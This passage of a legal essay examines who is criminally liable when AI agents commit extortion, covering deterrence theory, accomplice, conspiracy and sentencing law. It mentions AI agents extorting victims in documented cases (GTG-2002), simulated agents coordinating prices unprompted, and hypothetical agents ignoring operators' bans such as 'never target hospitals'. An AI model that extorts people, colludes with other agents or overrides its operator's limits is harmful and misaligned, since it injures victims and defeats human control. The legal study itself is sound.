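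Nerantzi and Sartor think an AI agent can have an intention in the technical sense. Criminal law treats the chosen means as intended, as well as the final aim, so someone who uses blackmail to make a profit intends the blackmail. But guilt also requires the capacity to respond to moral reasons. A small child can act intentionally without that capacity, and Nerantzi and Sartor think the same is true of today's agents.

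That leaves an unattractive choice between weakening the requirement of guilt and letting the crime go unpunished. Making companies liable would reopen an old dispute between Anglo-American lawyers, who accept corporate guilt, and German lawyers, who do not. Nerantzi and Sartor therefore ask how to prevent the crime rather than who is to blame. They propose a system of sanctions for AI agents that is separate from criminal law and takes its design from economics.

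In the theory that the economist Gary Becker developed in the late 1960s, an offender compares the gain from a crime (G) with the sanction (S) multiplied by the probability of suffering it (p). The crime is worth committing only if G is greater than p × S. If a threat would bring in $100,000 and the chance of punishment is one in four, the sanction has to exceed $400,000 to deter it.

Becker's theory of deterrence has two well-known faults when applied to human criminals. People misjudge risks and act on impulse, and punishing them purely to deter others uses them as instruments. Hegel complained that deterrence treats human beings like dogs threatened with a stick. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that neither fault matters for an agent built to calculate expected gains, because it weighs risks and rewards as Becker's theory assumes people do and has no moral rights. They call such an agent *machina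 economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economics.

Their proposal would not apply to Doyle's case, since he is guilty under ordinary law. It would apply to Marsh's only if neither he nor the provider could reasonably have foreseen the threats, and the provider probably could have, given its test results.

### What a sanction does to software

If a court ordered the deletion of Marsh's agent, he could start another on the same model within minutes. Gervais and Nay raise this objection themselves, writing that agents can "shape shift into other instantiations", which makes punishment after the event ineffective. Deleting the whole model would do more, but it would also take the model away from every lawful customer, and any downloaded copies would survive. A fine would be no better, because the developer or deployer would ultimately pay it.

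Abbott and Sarch have a partial answer, because the penalties they consider could fall on the people and companies behind the system, who cannot copy themselves. But if a court is going to penalise those people and companies anyway, it gains little by convicting the software first. This is one reason to prefer the changes to human liability that Abbott and Sarch recommend.

Nerantzi and Sartor can give a better reply. On their account, the sanction does not need to hurt the agent, because it deters the agent by weighing against the act when the agent calculates what to do. Any copy that calculates in the same way is also deterred.

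This works only for an agent that makes such a calculation. The agents in the documented extortions run on language models, which have no explicit table of gains and losses where a legislator could enter a penalty. Someone also has to install the deterrent, and an operator who wants to extort money will look for an agent without it. Besides, a designer who can make an agent weigh a penalty for blackmail could presumably forbid it to blackmail anyone, which seems simpler for a crime that society wants to eliminate. Nerantzi and Sartor recognise that designers might build agents whose overriding goal is to obey the law.

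A research project described on the Max Planck Institute's *AI crime* page would place agents in a new category between persons and things, able to act intentionally but not to deserve punishment. Agents would have a built-in compliance mechanism, such as a deterrence formula. Only people who fail to install the mechanism or who delegate carelessly could be punished. Marsh could then be charged over how he delegated, but not with blackmail.

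## Whether someone can intend a crime whose victim and price they did not choose

Doyle told his agent to extort the accountancy firm's clients, but he didn't pick the ten who received threats or decide what each should pay. His lawyer might admit that Doyle wanted to extort somebody but argue that nobody can intend to extort a dentist he has never heard of for a sum he has never seen. If that argument worked, an operator could protect himself by leaving the choices to the agent.

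Someone can intend a crime without choosing a particular victim or price, even when no AI is involved. Suppose a man pushes the same letter through every door in a street, demanding a month's wages and threatening to tell the recipient's family what they did. He doesn't know who lives there or what they earn, but he intends to extort every one of them. English judges took a similar approach to burglars' tools in *Regina v Ellames* (1974). Someone who carries such tools commits an offence if he intends to use them for some burglary, theft or cheat, and the prosecution need not prove which one.

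Unlike the letter-writer, who left his victims to chance, Doyle let an AI agent compare potential victims and choose among them. The closest guidance comes from cases in which one person helped with a crime and let others decide which crime to commit.

### The guide who did not know what the attack would be

The leading case is the House of Lords' *R v Maxwell* (1978), also known as *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell*. James Maxwell belonged to the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF), an illegal loyalist group. In January 1976 he used his own car to guide another car to the Crosskeys Inn, a country pub with a Roman Catholic owner, and then drove home. A man from the other car left a pipe bomb in the hallway while 30 to 40 people were in the bar. The owner's son pulled out the burning fuse and threw it into the road, where the detonator exploded. Maxwell told the police, "I knew something was on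 but nobody told me what it was."

The House of Lords upheld Maxwell's convictions for explosives offences. In *The Queen v Brian Shivers*, Northern Ireland's Lord Chief Justice, Morgan (2013), later summarised the rule. An accomplice need not know which crime the others will commit if he has a limited number of possible crimes in mind, intentionally helps, and the others commit one of those crimes. Maxwell knew the UVF's methods, so he must have realised that a bombing was an obvious possibility.

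The Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Bainbridge* (1959) sets the minimum an accomplice must know. Bainbridge supplied cutting equipment that thieves used to break into a bank. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases*, he admitted foreseeing something illegal but denied knowing the details. The court upheld his conviction because an accomplice has to know only the type of crime, not which bank or which night. Knowing only that the buyers planned something illegal would not have been enough. If he had thought they only wanted to cut up stolen goods, he would not have been an accessory to the break-in.

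*Maxwell* extended this from one type of crime to a short list. Under either case, extortion is the type of crime Doyle had in mind, and the dentist is a detail. An operator who has no particular type of crime in mind is harder to deal with. Morgan notes that courts will find evidence only in exceptional cases that an accomplice gave the others "a completely blank cheque".

### Foreseeing a crime and intending it

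Maxwell's companions did what they had set out to do, but sometimes one participant goes beyond the plan. In *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 appeal from Hong Kong, the Privy Council in London held that when two people set out to commit one crime and one of them committed another, his partner was also guilty of the second crime if he had foreseen it as a possibility and carried on. A burglar who realised that his partner might kill someone could therefore be guilty of murder without wanting anyone to die.

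The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016). Jogee's friend Hirsi stabbed a man with a knife while Jogee brandished a bottle and shouted encouragement. The trial judge told the jury to convict Jogee of murder if he had realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm. The Supreme Court held that this realisation was only evidence that Jogee intended to help Hirsi cause such harm, and that the jury still had to decide whether he had that intention. A second jury later convicted him of manslaughter.

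Part of the objection to the old rule was that it made murder easier to prove against the helper than against the killer. To convict Hirsi of murder, the prosecution had to prove that he intended at least serious injury, but to convict Jogee it only had to prove he foresaw that Hirsi might act with that intent.

Hughes and Toulson also explain that an intention can be conditional. Bank robbers who carry guns usually hope not to use them, but a jury may conclude that they intended to shoot if they met resistance. A helper's intention may be narrower than the crime that follows. If one person encourages another to borrow a bicycle without permission and return it, but the other keeps it, only the person who kept it is guilty of theft.

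Suppose an operator orders an agent to copy a company's files for a competitor and suspects that it may also blackmail the company. Under *Chan Wing-siu*, on which Krook relies, that suspicion would be enough to convict him of the blackmail. In England after *Jogee*, the jury must also be sure that he meant the agent to blackmail the company if the occasion arose. They could easily be sure if he had opened an account to receive the ransom. If his suspicion is the only evidence of that intent, they should acquit him of the blackmail.

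Later in 2016, the highest courts of Australia and Hong Kong declined to follow *Jogee*, so the law there remains closer to the older rule. England seems unlikely to return to it soon. The Law Commission's 2026 consultation on homicide makes no provisional proposals to reform the law on accomplices, according to Libertas Chambers' *Dr Felicity Gerry KC cited in the Law Commission Consultation Paper* (2026).

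### What American accomplices must know

In *Rosemond v. United States* (Kagan, 2014), the US Supreme Court considered how much of a crime an accomplice must intend. Justus Rosemond and two others tried to sell a pound of marijuana in a park. The buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and someone from the sellers' car fired a handgun. Witnesses disagreed about who fired, so the prosecution argued that Rosemond had at least helped with an armed drug deal, which carries a much longer sentence than an unarmed one.

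The Supreme Court held that an accomplice's intent must cover the entire crime, including the gun. But someone who takes an active part while knowing that a partner will be armed intends an armed deal, even if he would have preferred that there be no gun. He must learn about the gun early enough to have a realistic chance to leave. The trial judge had not explained this to the jury, so the Court set aside the decision upholding Rosemond's conviction and returned the case to the appeals court.

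In *Rosemond*, Justice Kagan gives the example of a getaway driver who argues for robbing a convenience store but goes along when his partners choose a national bank. He intends the bank robbery, whether or not he "would have planned the identical crime". The purpose required of an American accomplice is therefore easier to prove than it sounds, because active participation with full knowledge is enough.

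In *Rosemond*, the Supreme Court said that an intent to help with a different or lesser crime is not usually enough to make someone an accomplice to the crime charged. The main exception is the natural-and-probable-consequences rule, under which an accomplice to one crime is also guilty of another that was a natural and probable result of it. The Court took no position on this rule.

An earlier form of the rule existed in English law. The eighteenth-century judge Michael Foster wrote that if A advised B to rob C, and B killed C during the robbery, A was an accessory to the murder. English courts moved away from this view in the nineteenth century. In *Collison* (1831), as Hughes and Toulson recount, two men went out at night to steal apples, and one of them attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The other was guilty of the attack only if they had also set out intending to use extreme violence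 against anyone who tried to catch them.

Parts of the United States still use the older approach. Kansas, Minnesota and Wisconsin have versions of it in their statutes, and some federal appeals courts have applied it. In 2018, California passed a law that ended its use in convicting people of murder but kept it for most other crimes. The *Model Penal Code* leaves it out, and courts in Nevada and New Mexico have rejected it.

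American law also covers people who take care not to find out. For wilful blindness, the US Supreme Court's *Global Tech Appliances* (2011) requires that the defendant believe a fact very probably exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning it. In that case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The dispute was civil, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

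The two requirements make wilful blindness harder to prove than recklessness. An operator who does not read his agent's reports is wilfully blind only if he strongly suspects what they contain and avoids them for that reason.

### How far the accomplice cases fit an agent

A court could not simply apply the accomplice rules to an operator, because an AI agent commits no crime for him to be an accessory to. The court would have to treat him as the perpetrator and decide whether he had the intent that extortion requires. The accomplice cases would help only by showing how specific that intent must be.

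A defence lawyer could object that those cases allowed the helper's intent to be vague because someone else's was precise. The men in the Cortina knew what they were going to do, so the House of Lords only had to decide how much of their plan Maxwell had to share. When an AI agent makes the plan, the law recognises no intent but the operator's, so that vague intent has to be enough for the whole crime.

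The case of the hundred identical letters answers most of this objection. The letter-writer is guilty even though nobody else in that case has any intent, because the offence requires an intent to gain money through threats but not a particular victim or sum. An operator is also more to blame than Maxwell was for a choice he leaves open, because he gives the orders and can usually cancel them, whereas Maxwell took orders from the people who would choose.

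Two differences help the operator. Maxwell could judge from the UVF's record of shootings and bombings what it might do, but the operator of a newly released agent may have little idea what it will do with a loosely worded instruction. The court would then have to work out what he had in mind mostly from the instruction.

An AI agent cannot agree to a plan. Hughes and Toulson let a jury infer a tacit agreement between people, for example from how they behaved together. The agent's behaviour can show what it was pursuing, but not that the operator had accepted that aim. To find that he had, the jury needs something he wrote, gave the agent access to, or did after seeing its results.

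### Three instructions

Imagine three operators who use the same agent, which can break into networks, copy files and send messages. The first tells it to extort a named firm for $200,000. The second has already explained that the business is stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, and tells the agent to find firms and charge what they will bear. The third writes only: make money and do not tell me how. In each case the agent steals a firm's data and demands a ransom. The likely results are:

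| Instruction | Intent to extort | Victim | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort this firm for $200,000 | Clear | The operator chose it | The operator chose it |
| Find firms and charge what they will bear | Clear | He is guilty whichever firm the agent picks | He is guilty whatever the agent demands |
| Make money and do not tell me how | Doubtful unless he had extortion in mind | Irrelevant unless he had extortion in mind | Irrelevant unless he had extortion in mind |

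The first operator chose both the victim and the price, so problems arise only if the agent changes them. If it finds the firm's insurance policy and demands $350,000 instead, the operator is still guilty of extorting the firm. The sum may affect his sentence, but it is not part of the offence. Foster's account, which Hughes and Toulson quote, similarly treats a change of time, place or method as a variation that does not release the person who ordered the crime.

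If the agent confuses two firms with similar names and threatens the wrong one, the operator is probably guilty of that extortion too. Krook recounts the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murdering the child, although he had meant to kill his wife.

The case is different if the named firm refuses to pay and the agent decides to extort its biggest customer instead, because the operator ordered only the first extortion. To find that he intended the second, a jury would need evidence that he meant the agent to look for other victims, such as an earlier message telling it to get the money from somewhere.

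The second operator is in a worse position than Maxwell, who had not asked anyone to choose. The operator knew the type of crime, wanted it to happen and told the agent to find the victims. Saying he had pictured large companies with good insurance would not help him, just as having pictured a convenience store does not help a getaway driver. Leaving the price open doesn't help him either, because "what they will bear" is an instruction about the price, and the agent followed it.

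A harder question is whether "firms" includes the people who work for them. One of the profit plans in GTG-2002 proposed extorting the individuals named in the stolen files. If the second operator's agent did that, it would be committing the same type of crime to get the same money, so *Bainbridge* suggests that the operator would be guilty. His lawyer would reply that he had limited the scheme to firms. That reply is weak unless he meant "firms" as a limit, rather than using the word only because firms were the obvious place to find data.

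The third operator's guilt depends on what he expected the agent to do. If he expected it to sell handmade furniture, he did not intend extortion. If he expected it to do something illegal but had no idea what, he resembles the version of Bainbridge who knew only that the buyers planned something illegal, and an English court should acquit him of blackmail.

He might instead have given the agent a folder of stolen medical records. There are only a few ways to make money from them, and the obvious ones are selling them or threatening to publish them. If he realised this and was content with either, he would be guilty, under the reasoning in *Maxwell*, of whichever crime the agent chose, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that he preferred it to the other.

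In an American court, the instruction "do not tell me how" could be the deliberate action that wilful blindness requires. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the person who gave it believed it highly probable that the agent was extorting people. Even then, wilful blindness replaces only knowledge, while the federal statutes require an intent to extort. The prosecutor could argue that he effectively knew about the extortion and that keeping the agent running showed that he intended it. The inference from knowledge to intent comes from *Rosemond*, where the defendant had taken an active part in a crime with other people. Extending it to someone who runs the whole scheme is reasonable, but no court in these cases had to decide whether it applies.

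The natural-and-probable-consequences rule probably would not apply to the third operator, because it makes an accomplice liable for a further crime by another person, and this operator has no human partner. It could apply if two people ran the agent together and agreed only to steal firms' data, but one of them then used the agent to extort the firms.

### The hospital the operator would have spared

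Suppose the second operator's agent picks a hospital to extort. The operator is horrified and truthfully says he would have ruled it out if asked. He is no less guilty of the extortion, because he left the choice of victim open. His preference is no more relevant than the getaway driver's preference for a smaller robbery.

A defendant has a better argument that he did not intend the crime if he wrote "never target hospitals" in the agent's instructions and the agent targeted one anyway. Under *Chan Wing-siu*, that instruction could have helped to convict him, because it proves that he foresaw the possibility. After *Jogee*, it is also good evidence that he did not intend the attack. Kagan discusses a similar accomplice, who agrees to a drug deal on condition that nobody brings a gun and notices one under a partner's jacket only once the deal is under way. A jury may find that he intended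 only an unarmed sale.

Older English law also gives some support to an operator who set a limit. In *Saunders and Archer*, Archer had advised a husband on the poison to use on his wife. The judges thought Archer was not an accessory to the child's death, since he had agreed only to the killing of the wife and the husband had let the child eat the poisoned apple. Foster likewise wrote that someone who commits a different kind of crime from the one he was asked to commit "will stand single in that offence".

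However, under Foster's rule, someone can still be punished. The husband was held responsible for the child's death, and Hirsi was guilty of murder whatever the court decided about Jogee. But if an agent ignores the ban on targeting hospitals and the operator is not guilty, nobody is. A court might therefore prefer to treat the ban as a failed precaution in a scheme whose whole purpose was extortion. That reading is stronger because extorting a hospital is still the same type of crime.

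The better view is that an honest and specific ban should create real doubt about the operator's guilt for the hospital, because *Jogee* makes guilt depend on what the defendant himself intended. The ban would not affect his guilt for the other firms. It would protect him less if the agent had mistaken the hospital for an ordinary company. He had authorised the extortion of companies, and the mistake would not change his intention, just as the husband's intention did not change when the wrong person ate the apple. The operator could then be guilty if the agent made a mistake but not if it disobeyed him, which is odd when the law gives no weight to the agent's state of mind.

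The operator's position changes once he reads that the agent has broken into a hospital. If he then lets it send the demand, a jury could readily conclude that he intended it, whatever his instructions said. The accomplice who spots the gun may put people in danger by walking away in the middle of the deal, and Kagan allows for that, but an operator can usually stop an agent without risk to anyone.

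An operator who first learns of the extortion when the ransom arrives cannot then become guilty of it. In the *Shivers* case, the trial judge found that Brian Shivers had burned the car used by gunmen who murdered two soldiers at an army base in 2009, and convicted him of the murders. The appeal judges allowed his appeal because helping after a murder, even with full knowledge of it, does not make someone guilty of the murder. A second court later acquitted him. An operator who keeps the hospital's money may commit a money-laundering offence, but his guilt for the extortion depends on what he intended before the demand was sent.

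### A threat the operator never approved

Now suppose the operator did intend to extort the hospital and let the agent threaten to publish patients' records, but never meant it to carry out the threat. The agent publishes the records when the deadline passes. The operator is still guilty of extortion, because the offence was complete when the agent sent the demand. Publication is a further harm, but he is guilty of a further offence for it only if he had the mental element that offence requires.

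Conditional intention will often supply the required intent. A ransom note with a deadline and rising penalties, like those in GTG-2002, describes what will happen if the victim refuses to pay. If the operator read and approved such a note, and gave the agent the means to publish the stolen data, a jury may well reject his claim that it was a bluff and treat him like bank robbers who planned to shoot if necessary but hoped not to.

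The inference is much weaker if the operator had told the agent never to publish anything. In *Regina v Gamble* (1989), two men had helped with what they thought would be a punishment shooting in the legs, but their companions killed the victim instead. The judge refused to hold the two men liable for a death they did not intend, caused by an act they had not contemplated. An operator who had sincerely forbidden publication could make a similar argument.

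An operator who did not intend the crime might still be guilty of an offence that requires less than intention. In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to recklessly disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. An operator who knew that his agent sometimes ignored instructions, and let it keep patients' records anyway, could be reckless about their disclosure. He would not necessarily be guilty of an offence that required him to want the patients to suffer.

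The operator's intent is most doubtful when someone dies. Suppose the agent locks the hospital's computers to increase the pressure, and a patient dies because doctors can't see her records. To convict the operator of murder, an English court would have to find that he intended to kill or to cause serious injury, and an extortionist who wants a ransom usually intends neither. In *Regina v Gilmour* (2000), a man went along with a fire-bombing without expecting serious injury. His accomplices used far more accelerant than he had anticipated and three people died, but he was guilty of manslaughter rather than murder.

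The operator could also be guilty of manslaughter. Hughes and Toulson explain that someone who takes part in an unlawful act is guilty of it if a death results and all sober and reasonable people would have realised that the act carried a risk of some harm to another person. Locking a hospital's computers plausibly meets that test, but copying an accountancy firm's files does not. The exception is where the death results from an overwhelming later act that nobody in the defendant's position could have contemplated. An operator who sent an agent to lock the computers of any organisation it could reach would struggle to rely on this exception, because those organisations include hospitals. An operator who authorised only the copying of files, and told the agent to leave every system running, would have a much stronger defence to manslaughter but no better defence to the extortion.

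## What changes when the planner has no human accomplices

An operator who tells an agent to find firms and demand as much as they will pay is guilty of extortion whether or not anyone helped him. But criminal law has further rules for people who organise crimes, which let prosecutors bring charges early, hold an organiser responsible for what his partners did and seek a longer sentence for him. Legislators and judges developed these rules with gangs in mind, and most apply only if the organiser has other people to organise.

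### Agreeing with an agent

Conspiracy, the agreement to commit a crime, is an offence in itself. The general US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 371, applies when "two or more persons conspire" and at least one of them does something to carry out the plan. In England, the Criminal Law Act 1977 requires the defendant to agree with "any other person or persons". If an operator gives an AI agent a plan and the agent agrees to carry it out, the operator is the only person involved, so the agreement meets neither requirement.

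Traditionally, a conspiracy requires at least two people who genuinely agree to commit a crime. In *Sears v. United States* (1965), a federal appeals court held that a defendant cannot conspire with a government informer alone, because the informer never means to go through with the crime. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s "unilateral" approach, it is enough that the defendant agreed with another person, whatever that person secretly intended. Indiana's highest court followed this approach in *Garcia v. State* (1979), upholding the conspiracy conviction of a woman who had arranged to have her husband killed. She had made the arrangement with a man who was helping the police and a detective posing as a hired killer, neither of whom meant to kill anyone.

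The unilateral version of conspiracy still requires a partner, and the Code's definition of "person" does not include an AI agent. This version otherwise looks like a better fit for AI, because the partner's state of mind no longer matters.

A prosecutor could argue that the reasoning behind the unilateral version of conspiracy applies anyway. Garcia was dangerous because she had settled on a murder and believed she had found help, and an operator with a capable agent actually has help. But conspiracy law also exists because people in a group influence one another. In *Callanan v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court explained that a group is more likely to succeed than an individual and its members are less likely to back out. An agent can make a crime more likely to succeed, but the operator has promised nothing to anyone and can stop without letting a partner down. Treating his instructions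 as a conspiracy would come close to punishing him for writing down a plan.

None of this helps two people who run an agent together, because they still conspire with each other, however many decisions they leave to the agent.

### Asking an agent to commit a crime

Solicitation is the offence of asking someone else to commit a crime, and it is complete even if the other person refuses. The *Model Penal Code* applies it to anyone who "commands, encourages or requests another person" to commit the crime. An instruction to an agent is a command, but there is no other person. The federal solicitation statute, 18 U.S.C. § 373, also requires another person and covers only felonies involving physical force, so it would not usually cover a threat to publish stolen files even if the operator had asked a human to make it.

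A man on a criminal forum might believe he is hiring a human hacker when he is messaging a bot. He could arguably be guilty of solicitation, because under the Code a request need not reach the person it was meant for. If he had known it was a bot, he would not be guilty of solicitation, which is odd because he would be no less dangerous.

The Code partly fills this gap through the law of attempt. A person attempts a crime if he takes a "substantial step" towards it, and the Code's examples include "soliciting an innocent agent" to carry out part of the offence. The drafters were thinking of human agents, but the list is not exhaustive, so a court could treat an instruction to an AI agent the same way if the instruction strongly confirmed the operator's criminal purpose.

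### What prosecutors lose

Prosecutors must wait longer before they can charge a planner who has no human accomplices. Two people who agree to extort a firm are guilty of conspiracy as soon as one of them takes some small step, such as renting a server. Attempt applies later, because English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which can be a demanding test. In *R v Geddes* (1996), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had entered a school and left behind a rucksack containing a knife, rope and tape. He had apparently planned to abduct a child but had not approached any pupils.

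An operator who has written his instructions but not started the agent is probably still only preparing, at least in England. Once he starts it, he has done everything he means to do himself, like someone who has posted a blackmail letter. The case for charging him with attempt is then strong, and the US federal computer crime statute covers attempts as well as completed offences. The agent's first break-in is also a crime. But the police may have only hours to intervene between the launch and the ransom note, whereas a gang can spend weeks recruiting and planning, while its members are already guilty of conspiracy.

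Without human accomplices, prosecutors also lose a way to hold the planner liable for crimes that go beyond the plan. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a conspirator is guilty of crimes his partners commit to further the conspiracy if he could reasonably have foreseen them. Daniel Pinkerton was guilty of liquor tax offences committed by his brother Walter, although Daniel was in prison when Walter committed some of them.

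Under the *Pinkerton* rule, if a human partner had ignored the operator's instruction to "never target hospitals", a federal prosecutor would need to show only that the attack furthered their conspiracy and was foreseeable. An AI agent commits no crime that the law could attribute to the operator, so the prosecutor has to prove that he wilfully caused the attack, which is much harder. This difference matters mainly in federal cases, because the *Model Penal Code* rejects *Pinkerton* and English law has no such rule.

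Prosecutors also lose a source of evidence. Courts generally refuse to accept an out-of-court statement as proof of what it asserts, but federal judges make an exception for statements that one conspirator makes to further the conspiracy. If the bookkeeper's partner had written to a courier that the bookkeeper would name the price on Friday, the prosecution could use the message against her. A lone operator has no partner to write such messages, or to testify against him in return for a lighter sentence.

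Prosecutors have less need for the coconspirator exception to hearsay when the operator worked with an AI agent instead of people. The federal hearsay rule covers only statements by a person, so an agent's log arguably falls outside it, and prosecutors can use the operator's own instructions against him without the exception. They still have to show that the log is genuine.

### The $129 million indictment

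When people use AI together, prosecutors can bring all the ordinary charges. In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced the indictment of three men on allegations that they took about $129 million from companies around the world (Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). The men are presumed innocent, and all three were then awaiting extradition from Spain or the United Kingdom.

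The alleged method combined AI with old-fashioned fraud. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an employee would receive an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, the defendants used AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes his face. They then sent the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, who explained where to wire the money. One of the men had a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call" for this conversation. *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) lists losses of nearly $5 million for a Missouri hospital system and more than $11 million for a British technology company.

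*Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that each man faces seven counts: one each of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money, and two each of aggravated identity theft and money laundering. None of these offences depends on the use of AI. The allegations describe people choosing the companies and the amounts and using AI as a disguise, so they leave open how a court would treat an AI agent that made those choices.

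If one man had done this with a team of AI agents, prosecutors would have had to drop the two conspiracy counts. The other five could remain, and the wire fraud and money laundering counts each carry up to 20 years. Losing the conspiracy counts may therefore matter little when the crime is complete and the offender is known. It matters more when the police discover the plan before the crime or when the agent does something the operator did not order.

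### Price-fixing and the need for an agreement

Competition law has already had to deal with people who let software choose prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against price-fixing, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. A seller who independently sets a high price does not break it, even if every rival does the same.

In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), sellers of posters on Amazon Marketplace used commercial software that collected competitors' prices and applied rules set by the seller, according to the Department of Justice's *Information*. David Topkins discussed prices with rival sellers and agreed to fix the prices of certain posters, according to the department's *Plea Agreement* (2015). He then wrote code that made his company's software keep to the agreement. Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine in what the department called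 its first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy specifically targeting e-commerce.

The software did not make the case harder, because the sellers had reached an agreement before it set any prices. An agreement is harder to find when competitors never speak to one another but all buy pricing software from the same company. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had done this. The court found that the hotels' separate licences with the software company did not restrain competition between them.

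The position is different if the software pools rivals' private information. The Justice Department brought a civil case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and in November 2025 announced a proposed settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. A New York law passed that year goes further for residential landlords. It covers software that coordinates rents between competitors, and it applies to those who act with reckless disregard as well as those who act knowingly. California's 2025 law on shared pricing algorithms covers more industries, but its main prohibition still requires a contract, combination or conspiracy.

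Two extortionists who separately rent the same agent are like the Las Vegas hotels. Using the same agent to set their ransoms does not by itself mean they conspired with each other, though each may have conspired with a criminal who rents it to them. If their agents start coordinating demands without being told to, as the simulated vending businesses did with prices, there is still no agreement between people. For pricing, New York wrote a rule aimed at the shared software. Legislators could do the same for extortion, but the need is less pressing because extortion, unlike high prices, is already a crime when one person does it alone.

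### Ten agents and nobody to lead

The increase for organisers and leaders under § 3B1.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines depends on other people's guilt. The U.S. Sentencing Commission explains that the defendant counts towards the five participants normally needed for the full four-level increase. But he must have led at least one other participant to receive even the smallest increase, of two levels.

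People who unknowingly help with a crime are not participants, because participants must be criminally responsible. In *United States v. Mary Lynn Lewis*, a federal appeals court agreed that the defendant had "masterminded the entire scheme". She had chosen women to redeem coupons at a casino, told them what to do and paid them. But the court held that the women were not participants. An AI agent cannot be a participant either, even if it recorded details of the crime, because it cannot be criminally responsible. An operator who runs ten agents, each with its own task, therefore does not lead any participants.

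The guideline accepts "otherwise extensive" activity in place of five participants, but an operator who used only AI agents would still not have led another participant, however large the operation. Some federal appeals courts decide whether activity was extensive mainly by counting the people involved, including unwitting helpers whose services were particularly necessary to the crime. Others consider its whole scope, including how long it lasted, how complex it was and how much money it took. An operation run by agents might well be extensive under this broader test. But the First Circuit, which uses that test, says a supervisor must "control, organize, or manage criminal actors", and that managing criminal activities is not enough.

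An AI agent can also make it harder to prove who led a crime when there are human accomplices. In a drug case, the Eighth Circuit treated messages about what the defendant would charge as evidence that he had authority to set prices, which helped show that he was a leader. If a gang leaves pricing to an AI agent, prosecutors lose that kind of evidence.

The same definition of "participant" prevents an operator from claiming a sentence reduction as the agent's assistant. Section 3B1.2 lowers the offence level by four for a minimal participant, two for a minor participant, and three for someone in between. To qualify, the defendant must be substantially less culpable than the average participant. The Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Oscar Ivan Isaza-zapata* (1998) takes the meaning of "participant" from § 3B1.1, and U.S. Sentencing Commission training material states that the reduction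 is unavailable unless the offence involved more than one participant. An operator who says the agent planned everything while he only paid for the server therefore has no other participant to be compared with.

Overall, these rules favour the operator who replaces people with agents, because he avoids an increase he would probably have received. He also becomes ineligible for a reduction, but he would seldom have deserved it. This is partly justified, because a gang leader has drawn other people into crime and the lone operator has not. But the increase also reflects the size of a criminal organisation, and agents can give one person the reach of a gang. The guidelines are advisory, so a judge may impose a longer sentence for that reason.

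### How the agent's price enters the sentence

For extortion by serious threats, § 2B3.2 of the guidelines starts at level 18 and adds levels for the amount demanded or the victim's loss, whichever is greater, even if the victim never paid. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the dollar thresholds for inflation, effective 1 November 2026. A demand above $150,000 now adds two levels, one above $700,000 adds three, and one above $15 million adds the maximum of seven.

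Suppose a man with no criminal record tells ten AI agents to extort as much as they can from a firm. They steal its files, threaten to publish them and demand $800,000. The firm refuses to pay, and a jury convicts him of one count under § 1030(a)(7). The table compares him with a man who made the same demand while leading four human accomplices. The lone operator is assumed to qualify for a two-level reduction available to some first offenders. Anyone who receives the increase for being a leader is ineligible for that reduction.

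| | Operator with ten agents | Leader of four accomplices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 18 | 18 |
| Demand of $800,000 | +3 | +3 |
| Organiser or leader | 0 | +4 |
| First offender | −2 | 0 |
| Final level | 19 | 25 |
| Recommended sentence | 30–37 months | 57–60 months |

The leader's range would run to 71 months, but the maximum for the offence is five years.

The operator did not choose the $800,000, but it counts against him. Under the guidelines, he is responsible for acts that he commanded or wilfully caused, and he told the agents to demand as much as the firm would pay. If he had set a limit of $200,000 and they had ignored it, he could argue that he did not wilfully cause the higher demand. The prosecution could not respond that the demand was a foreseeable act by one of his partners, because that rule covers only crimes undertaken with other people. The argument would lower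 his offence level by one, but it would make no difference if the agents had demanded only $350,000.

The amount demanded matters much more under § 2B3.3, the guideline for blackmail without a threat of violence or comparable harm. The offense level starts at 9, and a demand of $100,000 adds six levels, while one of $800,000 adds fourteen.

In fraud cases, the calculation uses the loss rather than the demand. Loss includes money the victim did not pay if the defendant "purposely sought to inflict" that harm. An operator whose agent asked for far more than he wanted therefore has a better argument in attempted fraud than in extortion. If the victim paid, the prosecution needs to show only that the loss was reasonably foreseeable.

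None of these calculations includes a general increase for using AI. The Justice Department's Criminal Division recommended one, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Recommends AI-Specific Sentencing Enhancement*, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission does not have to follow such recommendations. In December 2025 the Commission (2025) proposed, as one option, a general adjustment for sophisticated criminal conduct, which could have lengthened a lone operator's sentence. Neither idea appears among the seven headings of the amendments that took effect in November 2026, and the Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) does not mention AI.

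A bill in Congress, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, would raise the maximum penalties for fraud and money laundering committed with the help of AI, to as much as 30 years in prison in some cases, according to BillTrack50's summary (2025). The summary does not list extortion among the offences the bill would change. As of June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced.

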